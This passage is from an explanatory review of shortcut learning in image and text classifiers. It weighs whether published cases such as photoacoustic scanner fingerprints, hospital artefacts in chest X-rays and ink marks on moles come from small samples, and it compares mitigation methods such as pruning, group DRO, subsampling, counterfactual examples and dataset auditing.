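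The narrow definition of a shortcut excludes rules based on coincidences, but people often cite the best-known shortcuts as a warning about small datasets. Whether those shortcuts support the warning depends on how many examples each model learned from and whether more data from the same source would have removed the correlation.

### Two networks and 250 diffraction images

X-rays passing through a crystal scatter into a pattern of sharp peaks, called Bragg reflections, whose positions depend on how the atoms are arranged. An image of this pattern is called a diffractogram. The titanium alloy Ti–6Al–4V contains two crystal forms, alpha and beta, and materials scientists use diffractograms to estimate the proportion of each.

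Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University compared two neural networks for analyzing X-ray diffractograms in a paper published in *Communications Materials* on 19 October 2026. According to Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates*, one network had first learned from ImageNet photographs, and the other from the same photographs and then from simulated diffractograms. The researchers fine-tuned both on only 250 experimental diffractograms, and both were highly accurate in conventional tests. Robustness tests and heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a prediction, then showed that the first network relied on background texture and pixel noise, while the second relied on the Bragg reflections.

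Both networks were research models. Because they had the same number of experimental images, sample size can't explain why one used the peaks and the other didn't. The extra training on simulations gave one network a different inductive bias, so it learned a different rule even though both rules fit the data well.

It is less clear why the noise matched the proportions. One possible reason is how researchers record such images. *Phase Identification in Synchrotron X-ray Diffraction Patterns of Ti–6Al–4V Using Computer Vision* describes networks trained on 3,008 patterns of the same alloy, taken from video sequences filmed during heat treatment. The share of beta changes gradually in such a video, and other things can drift at the same time, such as the detector's background signal. If the 250 images came from a few recordings of this kind, neighbouring frames would resemble one another in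 both composition and noise, and there would be far fewer than 250 independent observations. The match could then be a coincidence of those few recordings or an artefact that every heating run reproduces. Some of it might also be physical, since hotter crystals scatter more X-rays into the background. Radar Digital's account doesn't establish which of these explanations is right.

Simulations probably helped because a simulator has no ageing detector or warming laboratory to create such links unless someone programs one in. Yue, Mehdi and colleagues had earlier used a simulator to generate patterns for this alloy in *Exploring 2D X-Ray Diffraction Phase Fraction Analysis with Convolutional Neural Networks*. However, *opXRD* (2025), which introduces a public database of diffractograms from powdered materials, reports that models trained on simulated patterns had limited success on experimental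 ones, particularly noisy ones with a high background. Only 2,179 of the database's 92,552 diffractograms have labels, which suggests how scarce labelled data are in this field.

Heatmaps need careful reading. *LiNiO2/NiO Phase Prediction Using Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) includes a heatmap for a simulated pattern that highlighted seemingly empty regions instead of the diffraction spots. An empty region is good evidence if one of the two candidate crystals would have produced a spot there, so such a heatmap does not necessarily show a fault. The robustness tests on the titanium networks are therefore important evidence in addition to the heatmaps.

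### Scanners that leave a fingerprint

In photoacoustic imaging, a scanner sends laser pulses into the body, where tissue absorbs the light and gives off ultrasound. The images can show how much oxygen the blood carries. The technique is fairly new, and its datasets are small. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) used calf scans from 295 people, about half of whom had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs.

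The scans came from two machines with different faults, although they were the same model and a hospital might reasonably treat them as interchangeable. One had four broken sensors, which left streaks, and electrical interference, which left rings. In the other, every eighth sensor responded slightly too early. After the researchers wrote corrections for these faults, the images from the two machines became much more alike.

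A network could still tell the two classes apart perfectly. Bender and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random example of one class above a random example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. On corrected scans of 64 people who were not in the training data, the AUROC was 1.0. When the network was given only a patch of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image, the AUROC was still 0.74 with one wavelength of light and 0.98 with six.

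The researchers then trained networks to detect the disease, each time using scans of 96 people, half of them patients and half healthy. Each machine had scanned 48 of the people, and only the division of patients between the machines varied. The table shows the strength of the resulting correlation between machine and disease, from 0 to 1, and the probability that a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance if the two were unrelated.

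| How the 48 patients were divided | Correlation | Effect on the disease classifier | Probability by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 and 24 | 0 | No clear difference between machines | – |
| 30 and 18 | 0.25 | Bias already evident | 2.4% |
| 36 and 12 | 0.5 | Strong bias | About 1 in 600,000 |
| 48 and 0 | 1 | Predicts from the machine alone | Less than 1 in 10²⁷ |

At a correlation of 0.5, the first machine had scanned most of the healthy people in the training set, and the second had scanned most of the patients. The networks then recognised healthy people 50 percentage points more often if the first machine had scanned them (95% confidence interval 19 to 75). They detected the disease 31 points less often in patients scanned on that machine (0 to 62). The intervals are wide because the test set contained only 16 people for each combination of machine and health status. When the training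 data were balanced, the differences were 7 and 13 points, and both intervals included zero.

A test set with the same imbalance would have hidden the fault. The biased networks did well when the correlation between machine and disease was at least as strong in the test data as in training, and got steadily worse as it weakened or reversed. As the correlation in the training data grew, heatmaps shifted from the middle of the tissue to areas that could not contain signs of disease, such as the space above the skin. In the most extreme case, the networks focused on an arc left by the electrical interference.

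These were research models, and Bender and colleagues created the correlations themselves by choosing whom to include. In the clinical data they started from, the machine used was only weakly correlated with whether a person was a patient. Among the 292 people in the breakdown by machine, the first machine scanned 81 patients and 67 healthy people, and the second scanned 71 patients and 73 healthy people. The correlation is about 0.05, no more than one would expect by chance in a group of that size.

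Even so, this study is the closest documented case to a model learning a chance correlation. A correlation of 0.25 was enough to cause visible bias, and random assignment would produce one at least that strong in about one of every 40 datasets of 96 people. Bender and colleagues note that random variation can create such correlations in small datasets, as can differences in how hospitals recruit patients. The machine is also only one of many factors that may affect the images. Others they list include the operator and the room temperature. With 20 independent two-valued factors like these, the probability that at least one would reach 0.25 by chance would be about 39%. With only 24 people, a single factor would reach 0.5 by chance about 4% of the time.

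A network must also be able to read the factor from the image. The machines were very easy to identify, while the disease was hard to detect, with an AUROC of about 0.77. Bender and colleagues expect the same correlation to do less harm where the machines are harder to tell apart or the disease is easier to see. The two machines were also different versions of one model, so identical machines might leave more similar marks on the images. But repeating the experiments with a second type of network gave consistent results.

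Using a single scanner wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem. Sensors wear out and software changes, so if a clinic scans its healthy volunteers in spring and its patients in autumn, the scanner's condition will correlate with the diagnosis. Bender and colleagues warn that recruiting one group after the other creates this risk. Scanning more people in the same order wouldn't remove the correlation.

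### Wolves, horses and cartons

The best-known example in image recognition is a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow in the picture. It is poor evidence of how often such failures happen, because the researchers chose the pictures so that snow would match the wolf label, a detail that retellings often omit. In 20 pictures drawn at random, snow would almost never match every label, though some other feature that nobody would think to name might.

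Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, who built the classifier, showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier mistook a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. When the students had seen only the pictures and predictions, ten trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw which parts of each picture had influenced the predictions, only three still trusted it, and 25 mentioned snow.

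Later research confirmed that backgrounds influence models trained on ordinary image collections. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) cites work in which models classified the same object differently in different surroundings. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and found that networks could often identify the object's category from the background alone. They also found that more accurate networks tended to depend less on backgrounds.

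The copyright tags on the PASCAL horse pictures, by contrast, were an accident. Lapuschkin and colleagues found them by grouping a classifier's heatmaps by similarity, which lets a person check a few typical strategies instead of thousands of pictures. The classifier learned from about 5,000 pictures, nearly 300 of them showing horses. If a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag, that is almost 60, far too many to match one category by coincidence if each were an independent draw. But the tag identifies the source that supplied the picture, and someone who photographs horses will upload many of them, so the draws were not independent. Another crawl of the same website would probably have found more tagged horse pictures.

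A similar mark turned up in a much larger dataset, ImageNet, whose standard training set has almost 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 categories. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues report that many of its carton pictures have a watermark in Chinese characters, and that nearly every modern vision model they tested relied on it. Adding the watermark to other pictures made the models more likely to answer "carton".

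### Chest X-rays from different hospitals

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. Networks trained on images from one or two of the systems usually did worse on images from elsewhere. A model trained on images from both the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital had an AUROC of 0.93 on new images from those two sources, but 0.82 on images from Indiana.

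Part of the explanation was that pneumonia was recorded in 34% of the Mount Sinai images and only 1% of the NIH images. Another network could identify the hospital system almost without error. Simply ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would have given an AUROC of 0.86 on the combined test set, so much of the apparent skill could have come from recognizing the source. Heatmaps highlighted, among other things, the metal markers that technicians place in the picture to indicate left and right, which differ between hospitals.

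The researchers then resampled the data, much as the photoacoustic study did later. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the research model scored higher on new images from those two hospitals but not on images from Indiana. The link between hospital and pneumonia clearly came from which patients each source covered. With tens of thousands of images from each hospital, it could not have been a coincidence, and more images from the same two places would have preserved the gap.

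Compton and colleagues later found the same problem in other pairs of hospitals, and averages across hospitals can hide it.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups trained networks to recognise the disease in chest X-rays. Images of COVID-19 patients were scarce at first, so developers took them from new public collections and took images of other people from older ones. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained networks this way to see what they learn. One of their training sets combined a few hundred positive images, mostly from publications and websites, with negatives from an NIH collection of more than 100,000 images.

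The networks had an AUROC above 0.99 on new images from the same collections, but only between 0.7 and 0.8 on images from other hospitals. They relied partly on text markers and on the edges of the picture, where differences in positioning and cropping show. The researchers also built a second dataset from two collections in the same region of Spain, which should have been more alike, but the drop in performance was still large.

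When every positive comes from one collection and every negative from another, anything that differs between the two predicts the label perfectly, as in the last row of the photoacoustic table. The small number of positives may have added to the problem, since coincidental patterns are more likely in a few hundred images than in a larger set. But ten times as many images from the same two collections would still have differed in their markers and edges.

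In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) screened 2,212 studies of chest X-rays and CT scans, examined 62 in detail, and concluded that none of the models was suitable for clinical use. Some developers had taken their COVID-19-negative images from a collection of young children's X-rays, while their COVID-19 patients were adults, so a network could classify many images correctly by distinguishing children from adults.

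### Ink on the skin

The melanoma case is the only one here that involves a product on the market. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019, *JAMA Dermatology*) tested a neural network approved for sale in Europe and trained on more than 100,000 close-up images of skin. Dermatologists often mark the skin beside a suspicious mole with a purple surgical pen, for instance before removing the mole.

The researchers compared images of 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas with and without such markings:

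| Images | Harmless moles classified correctly | Melanomas detected |
|---|---|---|
| Without markings | 90 of 107 | 22 of 23 |
| With markings | 49 of 107 | 23 of 23 |
| Cropped to reduce the background | 104 of 107 | 23 of 23 |

Ink more than tripled the number of false alarms, from 17 to 58. Because the moles were the same in each row, this is strong evidence that the network reacted to the markings. Missing a melanoma because it had no ink would be a more dangerous error. That error did not appear in this test, but with only 23 melanomas, the test could have missed a moderate effect.

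Winkler and colleagues did not examine the training images, so they could only infer why the network linked markings to melanoma. They suspected that melanomas in the training set had markings more often than harmless moles did. This is plausible because doctors mark the moles that worry them, and it would make the link an artefact of that practice. With so many training images, coincidence is a poor explanation unless only a handful had markings, since a rare feature can mislead a network even in a large dataset. Nobody has published the count of marked images that would rule this out.

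In 2021, Winkler and colleagues reported that some designs of the scale bar that cameras add to skin images increased the same product's false alarms, as ink had. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, trained networks on public skin images with the mole covered up. The networks did better than chance at telling melanomas from harmless moles, so the surroundings contained clues to the diagnosis.

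### Do these cases show what small samples do?

| Case | Status of the system | Labelled training examples | Origin of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alloy diffractograms | Research | 250 | Cannot tell |
| Photoacoustic scans | Research | 96 people per network | Planted, but the weaker levels could arise by chance |
| Wolves and huskies | Demonstration | 20 | Planted |
| Tags on horse pictures | Research competition | About 5,000 | Artefact |
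| Pneumonia X-rays | Research | Tens of thousands or more | Artefact |
| COVID-19 X-rays | Research | A few hundred positives in one version, with far more negatives | Artefact |
| Marked moles | On the market | More than 100,000 | Probably an artefact |

None of these is a confirmed case of a model learning a chance pattern. The correlations that researchers did not plant arose mostly in the larger datasets, and more data from the same source would not have removed them. The horse tags and the pneumonia X-rays are therefore a reason to collect more examples only if they come from other sources.

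Small samples may still make an artefact more harmful. With few examples, a network may not learn to recognise the disease well, and so may rely more on the scanner if that is easier to recognise. A small sample also contains few exceptions, such as patients scanned on the "healthy" machine, and possibly none that are hard to classify. Bender and colleagues say that scarce data make models more susceptible to bias, but their disease experiments don't test this, because every training set had 96 people. The comparison of diffraction networks also kept the number of images fixed. A direct test would vary the number of people while keeping the correlation between scanner and disease constant. If networks trained on 1,000 people depended on the scanner less than networks trained on 100, sample size would be part of the cause.

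The absence of confirmed coincidences is weak evidence that they are rare, because published cases are a biased selection. A model that relies on an artefact passes the usual tests and reaches publication or even the market before it fails, so someone has to explain the failure. A model that relies on a coincidence fails on the first reasonably large batch of new data from the same source, and its developer will probably abandon it without finding out which feature caused the failure. Proving that the match was accidental would also take many more examples, which people who train on small samples usually don't have.

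The gene studies of the early 2000s, in which analysts picked a few genes out of thousands, are still the clearest evidence that chance patterns mislead researchers in practice. No comparable study has traced a deployed neural network's errors to a particular chance pattern.

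## Methods that reduce reliance on spurious features, and their costs

Collecting more independent examples from varied sources would weaken a chance pattern and expose most artefacts, but it may be expensive or impossible. A developer with a fixed dataset can instead change the training procedure, remove or reweight examples, or create new examples from existing ones. The choice depends largely on how much the developer knows about the unwanted feature.

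### Weight decay and input noise

Some methods require no knowledge of the spurious feature. *Weight decay*, also called ℓ2 regularization, adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the sum of the squared weights. Making a weight larger then lowers the total only if it reduces the average loss by more than it increases the penalty, which is unlikely if the larger weight helps with only a few examples.

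In a simple regression, suppose a feature occurs in a share q of the examples and a weight of 1 would explain their labels perfectly. If the penalty is λ times the squared weight, the best weight is

weight = q / (q + λ).

With λ = 0.001, a feature that occurs in half of all examples gets a weight of 0.998, while one that occurs in three of 60,000 gets 0.048.

Adding random noise to the training inputs makes a faint pattern harder to detect. In the regression formula from *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, noise lowers R, the squared strength of the pattern divided by the variance of the noise around it. If the added noise has ten times the standard deviation of the existing noise, R falls from 10,000 to about 99. With three patterned images in 60,000, the pattern's effect then falls from 33% of its maximum to 0.5%. But the noise also obscures the core feature,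 which raises the pattern's maximum effect and makes the model less accurate.

Yang and colleagues tested both methods on neural networks after planting a small shape in 1 to 100 pictures of clothing. With suitable settings, both lowered the spurious score and made the networks more accurate on test images that contained the shape, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary images. Neither method completely prevented the networks from learning the shape.

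Suitable settings are hard to find in practice. The researchers could measure the pattern's effect at each setting because they knew what the pattern was. A developer who doesn't know it can only watch the accuracy on ordinary images, which hardly changes when a network learns a rare pattern.

Other methods did worse. *Gradient clipping*, which limits how far a training step can move the weights, did not reduce reliance on the pattern without also reducing accuracy. Randomly shifting the CIFAR-10 photographs during training did not stop networks from learning the patterns in them. Yang and colleagues tried two *data deletion* methods, which are meant to make a trained network forget chosen examples. One continues training without those examples, and the other estimates how they changed the weights and reverses the change. Neither was effective, even though such methods start with a list of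 the examples to forget.

Weight decay works better against a rare feature in a large dataset than against a coincidence in a small one. Snow appeared in half of the ten wolf and husky photographs, so by the formula above it would keep almost all its weight. Weight decay can also lead a model to use snow alongside the animal's build, because it penalises large norms, and sharing the weight between two features gives a smaller norm than putting it all on one.

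### The guarantee from differential privacy

In its simplest form, differential privacy requires that for any two datasets that differ in one example, and any set of possible trained models,

probability of a model in the set, given one dataset ≤ e^ε × the same probability, given the other.

A smaller ε means a stronger guarantee. Training can provide this guarantee by capping each example's influence on every step and adding random noise to the steps.

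Under differential privacy, if a pattern occurs in k training examples, removing all of them can change the probability of any training outcome by a factor of up to e^(kε). With ε = 1, this factor is 2.7 for one example, 20 for three and about 22,000 for ten. The guarantee is therefore useful only for patterns that occur in very few examples, unless ε is so small that the model learns little of anything. The loss in accuracy can be large, and was about ten percentage points in the house-number recognition task that Feldman cites.

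### Removing the hardest examples

*Data pruning* means removing examples before training. Mulchandani and Kim (2025) found in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* that a few difficult examples can cause most of a network's reliance on a spurious feature.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and ranked the images by difficulty, measured as how far the network's predictions were from the correct labels early in training. They then drew a line through either the 100 hardest or the 100 easiest images of one class, 0.2% of the training set, and trained a new network. When the hardest images had the line, the network assigned almost every test image of another class to the first class if the line was added to it. When the easiest images had the line, the network made almost no such mistakes, because it relied on the line early in training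 but later stopped.

This is likely because learning the core feature soon removes most of the loss on easy examples. Hard examples still have a high loss, and the model can quickly reduce it by using the line.

The contrast was less complete for text, where adding the spurious feature to easy examples also had some effect. Mulchandani and Kim added the word "never" to 100 of the 57,498 contradictions in a version of MNLI without negation words. They then tested the model on sentence pairs from the other two classes with "never" added. Accuracy on the worse of the two classes was 67% for a model trained without the word, 55% when the word had been added to the easiest contradictions, and 1% when it had been added to the hardest.

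A developer can use this finding without knowing the spurious feature by removing the hardest few percent of training examples from every class. Mulchandani and Kim did this for one task in which only men wore glasses in the training pictures, and another in which dog sleds and skis shared snowy backgrounds. Reliance on the spurious feature fell in both, with no tuning of the training settings.

When the spurious correlation is strong, the method can increase a model's reliance on it. A model quickly learns to classify most waterbirds by the water behind them, so the hardest examples are mainly the exceptions, such as waterbirds on land. Removing those would strengthen the correlation. For Waterbirds and MNLI, Mulchandani and Kim therefore used labels for the spurious feature to remove hard examples only from the groups in which the correlation held. *Worst-group accuracy*, which is 100%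 minus the worst-group error, rose from 75% to 91% on Waterbirds and from 66% to 76% on MNLI. Average accuracy fell from 98% to 92% on Waterbirds and from 83% to 81% on MNLI.

NC State's *New Technique Overcomes Spurious Correlations Problem in AI*, a press release about the paper, recommends the technique even to developers who don't know why their model performs badly. But these developers may not know whether the correlation is weak enough for the technique to be safe. They may also lose the rare but useful examples that Feldman describes, since these tend to be hard. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) found in *DROP* that existing pruning algorithms, most of which aim to save computation, can produce highly biased classifiers.

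*Better than Balancing* describes a more targeted form of pruning, which estimates how much each training example contributes to the bias and removes those that contribute most. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) train a stronger model on a weaker model's labels, which can contain the weaker model's biases. They then retrain the stronger model on only the examples it is most confident about. This retraining improved results on several standard datasets without any labels for the spurious feature.

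### Reweighting by group

A developer who knows the spurious feature and has recorded it for every example can sort the examples into groups, one for each combination of label and feature value. *Reweighting* divides each example's loss by its group's share of the training set, so that all groups count equally. An example from a group that makes up 1% of the data has its loss multiplied by 100.

*Group distributionally robust optimization*, or group DRO, instead minimizes the loss of whichever group has the highest loss:

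minimize over models: the maximum over groups of (average loss in the group).

Sagawa and colleagues report that it is typically more effective than reweighting. On MNLI it reached a worst-group accuracy of 78%, slightly above the pruning result.

Reweighting has little effect on a model large enough to memorize the exceptions to a spurious pattern. Group DRO has the same weakness, because once the model has memorized them, its training loss is close to zero in every group. Strong weight decay can prevent this by making memorization harder, but in Sagawa and colleagues' large models, it also increased the average error.

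Another limitation is that group methods protect only the groups that the developer has listed. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that any division of a population into groups includes at least one group that is risky to omit. If the developer omits it, either ordinary training already does as well as possible on the listed groups, or group DRO could choose a solution that does worse than ordinary training on the omitted group. The theorem doesn't imply that every omitted group suffers.

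These methods can't correct a perfect coincidence, because one or more of the groups are empty. None of the ten photographs shows a wolf without snow or a husky with snow, so there are no exceptions to reweight. Even a developer who knows that snow is irrelevant has to find or create such a picture before these methods can help.

### Discarding data to balance the groups

*Subsampling* randomly discards examples from the larger groups until every group is as small as the smallest. Sagawa and colleagues found that it works for large models where reweighting fails. On the CelebA hair-colour task, a large network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the data with reweighting. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%.

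This is because subsampling changes how many examples a model has to memorize. In the earlier example of 1,000 bird photographs, the model had to memorize 50 if it used the background and 200 if it used shape. If the developer keeps the 50 exceptions and 50 of the other pictures, the background is misleading in half of the remaining 100, while the model misjudges the shape in only about 20, so it now has less to memorize if it uses shape.

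Subsampling can replace one known artefact with many unknown chance patterns, because a smaller dataset contains more coincidences. Waterbirds has 4,795 training photographs, and subsampling to balance the groups keeps 4.6% of them, or about 220. By the formula for the largest chance correlation, the strongest of 1,000 irrelevant features would have a correlation with the label of about 0.05 in the full set and 0.25 in the balanced one. A feature present in 2% of the photographs would drop from about 96 occurrences to about four, and four occurrences have a 1 in 8 chance of all having the same label.

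Sagawa and colleagues did not measure the new coincidences, but the lower worst-group errors suggest that this trade was worthwhile on the datasets they tested. A developer could reduce the effect of these coincidences by training several models on different random subsamples and averaging their predictions. Coincidences that depend on which examples were discarded would partly cancel out, but those within the smallest group would remain, because every subsample contains all of it. Balancing on one feature also leaves other features unbalanced, a problem also raised in the dispute over balancing language datasets.

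*Last-layer retraining* wastes less data. The developer trains a network on all the data, then freezes its features and retrains only the final layer, which combines them, on a small set with groups of equal size. This works if the network has learned the core feature but gives it too little weight. In the comparison by Mulchandani and Kim, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 75% to 90%, while average accuracy fell from 98% to 97%. The final layer can still overfit the small set. The ResNet-50 network used here has 2,048 features before its final layer, enough to fit almost any labels on 220 photographs unless the developer restricts the weights.

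### Do these methods beat ordinary training?

Gourabathina and colleagues compared their method, MARLA, with 24 others on seven datasets. MARLA sets aside part of the training data and finds the examples where an ordinary model gives the correct label a low probability. It then finds the few directions in the model's features along which these examples vary most, and learns a correction restricted to those directions. The table shows worst-group accuracy, in percent, when the methods had no group labels for training or choosing settings. *Just Train Twice* (JTT) trains a model, then trains another with extra copies of the examples the first one got wrong.

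| Dataset | Ordinary training | JTT | Last-layer retraining | MARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 71.2 | 89.0 | 90.1 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 57.6 | 48.3 | 73.7 | 82.8 |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 66.4 | 65.1 | 63.8 | 69.7 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 63.2 | 51.0 | 64.4 | 71.6 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 41.7 | 60.4 | 75.8 | 75.3 |
| GRACE (heart patients) | 93.3 | 67.2 | – | 94.2 |
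| MIMIC-IV (intensive care) | 72.1 | 72.1 | – | 78.2 |

The gains over ordinary training are large for some image datasets and small or negative elsewhere. On GRACE, none of the earlier methods that work without group labels beat ordinary training. MARLA beat it by 0.9 points, but its score had a standard deviation of 1.6 points over three runs. MARLA's inventors ran the comparison themselves, and they warn that the method can inherit errors from noisy labels.

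Some methods that seem to need no group labels use them to choose settings. With settings chosen this way, JTT's published worst-group accuracy is 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, far above the figures in the table, though differences in implementation may explain part of the gap. Using partial group information can also give worse results than using none. When Gourabathina and colleagues applied last-layer retraining to the chest X-rays with only the patients' race as group information, worst-group accuracy was 64%, compared with 76% without any group information, though the results varied widely between runs.

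Baseline results also vary between studies. With the same type of network, ordinary training reached 69% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group in this comparison and 75% in the one by Mulchandani and Kim, a difference larger than many of the reported gains. The method in *Out of Spuriousity* (Le and colleagues, 2025) extracts a part of a trained network that relies less on spurious features. Its reported advantage over other methods that don't use group labels may also depend on the baselines and tuning.

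### Counterfactual examples and expert labels

When the training set contains no exceptions to a spurious pattern, a developer can try to make some. Hackstein and Bender use a method called *counterfactual knowledge distillation*, which needs an image generator and an expert but no list of suspected features:

1. Train a classifier on the small dataset.
2. Have the generator alter training pictures just enough to change the classifier's answer.
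3. Ask the expert for the correct label of each altered picture.
4. Add the altered pictures to the training set with the expert's labels, and continue training.

If the wolf classifier relies on snow, the generator can change the classifier's answer from "wolf" to "husky" by replacing the snow with grass. The expert still labels the picture "wolf", so the training set gains an example it lacked, a wolf on grass. If the generator instead changes the animal's build, the expert agrees with the classifier's new answer, and the example reinforces the core feature.

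Hackstein and Bender tested the method on two CelebA tasks and on tissue slides, with few positive examples and ten times as many negatives. The table gives the *F1 score* in percent, which combines the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of actual positives that the classifier finds. *Batch balancing* gives the classifier equal numbers of both classes at each step, and *focal loss* reduces the influence of examples that the classifier already gets confidently right.

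| Task | Positives | Ordinary training | Batch balancing | Focal loss | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 100 | 77.2 | 77.6 | 83.3 | 89.6 |
| Smiling | 200 | 84.5 | 85.0 | 83.5 | 88.0 |
| Male | 100 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 85.7 | 88.1 |
| Male | 200 | 86.7 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 92.1 |
| Tumour | 100 | 86.9 | 87.8 | 90.6 | 92.0 |
| Tumour | 200 | 92.0 | 92.7 | 92.9 | 93.6 |

The largest gain over ordinary training is 12.4 points, for smiling with 100 positive examples, but focal loss achieves about half of that without any new labels. The gain over the best alternative in each row ranges from 0.7 to 6.3 points. The method scored lower on smiling with 200 positive examples than with 100, which suggests that differences of one or two points may be noise.

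A classifier trained on a larger, better-balanced dataset labelled the pictures instead of a human expert, so some of the improvement may reflect what it learned from the extra data. The researchers generated counterfactuals for 1,000 pictures, almost as many as the 1,100 in the smallest training sets. A human expert would need time to label them all, and might find some hard to judge if the generator produced unrealistic images. The generator must also change the spurious feature separately from the core feature, which could be difficult if it learned from the same few pictures.

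Other methods for known spurious features work by adding information. Pretraining on simulated data can help a network learn the right physics, and inoculation prompting can keep a language model from learning a cue that the developer can name.

### Auditing a dataset before training

An audit looks for risky features before anyone trains a model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the audit tool G-AUDIT, developed by researchers from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. G-AUDIT builds on *Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier method for medical images, and also works on text and tables.

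G-AUDIT calculates two numbers for every recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or the year of a scan. *Utility* measures how much information the attribute gives about the label, and *detectability* measures how well a model can infer the attribute from the input. An attribute needs both to become a shortcut. For example, an image model can't use the hospital to predict a disease if it can't infer the hospital from the image, and using the hospital wouldn't improve its predictions if the hospital is unrelated to the disease.

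Among 25,331 skin images, the attributes with the highest combined risk were the year and the images' original height and width. Height had a detectability of 0.89, even though Drenkow and colleagues had resized all the images beforehand. Height probably indicates which camera or clinic produced the image, and these leave other traces. Skin colour was moderately detectable, at 0.42, but had a utility of zero. The researchers also trained models with an artificial attribute to estimate the possible damage. A fully detectable attribute with about the same utility as the year could lower the AUROC by about 0.2 if its correlation with the label no longer held.

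The tool also flagged risks that an audit of patient characteristics alone would miss. In two of three tasks on 5,201 medical-record passages labelled for stigmatizing language, clinical specialty had higher utility than race or sex. In records of 34,386 intensive-care patients, many of the most detectable attributes were markers for missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature.

Such an audit can expose coincidences as well as artefacts, because it measures the match in the training set, whatever its cause. In the photoacoustic study, it could have flagged an accidental link between scanner and disease before training. But it covers only recorded attributes. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) gives the example of rulers, which often appear in a cancer clinic's skin images because doctors use them to track tumours. If nobody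 has recorded which images contain a ruler, G-AUDIT can't assess that attribute directly. A high score is only a warning, because an attribute such as age may be a genuine risk factor, and the developer still has to decide whether the model should use it.

### Which methods have faced coincidences?

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from artefacts and planted correlations. The last column of the table covers a harder case, in which an irrelevant feature matches every label in a small training set. None of these studies tested that case, so the entries are inferred from how the methods work.

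| Method | Correlations in the tests | Could it help with a perfect match in a small set? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay and input noise | Planted in 1 to 100 images | Not reliably, because the feature is not rare |
| Removing hard examples | Planted in 100 examples, or built into the data | Not reliably, because the remaining examples still match |
| Reweighting, group DRO and subsampling | Built into the data | No, because there are no exceptions |
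| Last-layer retraining | Built into the data | Only with new examples that break the match |
| Counterfactual examples | Whatever occurred in small training sets | Yes, if the generator can change the feature |
| Auditing | Recorded attributes of existing datasets | It can flag the feature but not remove its effect |

The patterns that Yang and colleagues planted in one to three images most closely resemble chance correlations in a large dataset, since a real feature that rare could easily occur in only one class by chance. For small datasets, Hackstein and Bender come closest to testing chance correlations. Their theory concerns coincidences among a few positive examples, and in their main experiments they removed differences between hospitals from the tissue slides. But CelebA also has artefacts, and the F1 scores don't separate the benefit of correcting these artefacts from the benefit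 of correcting coincidences.
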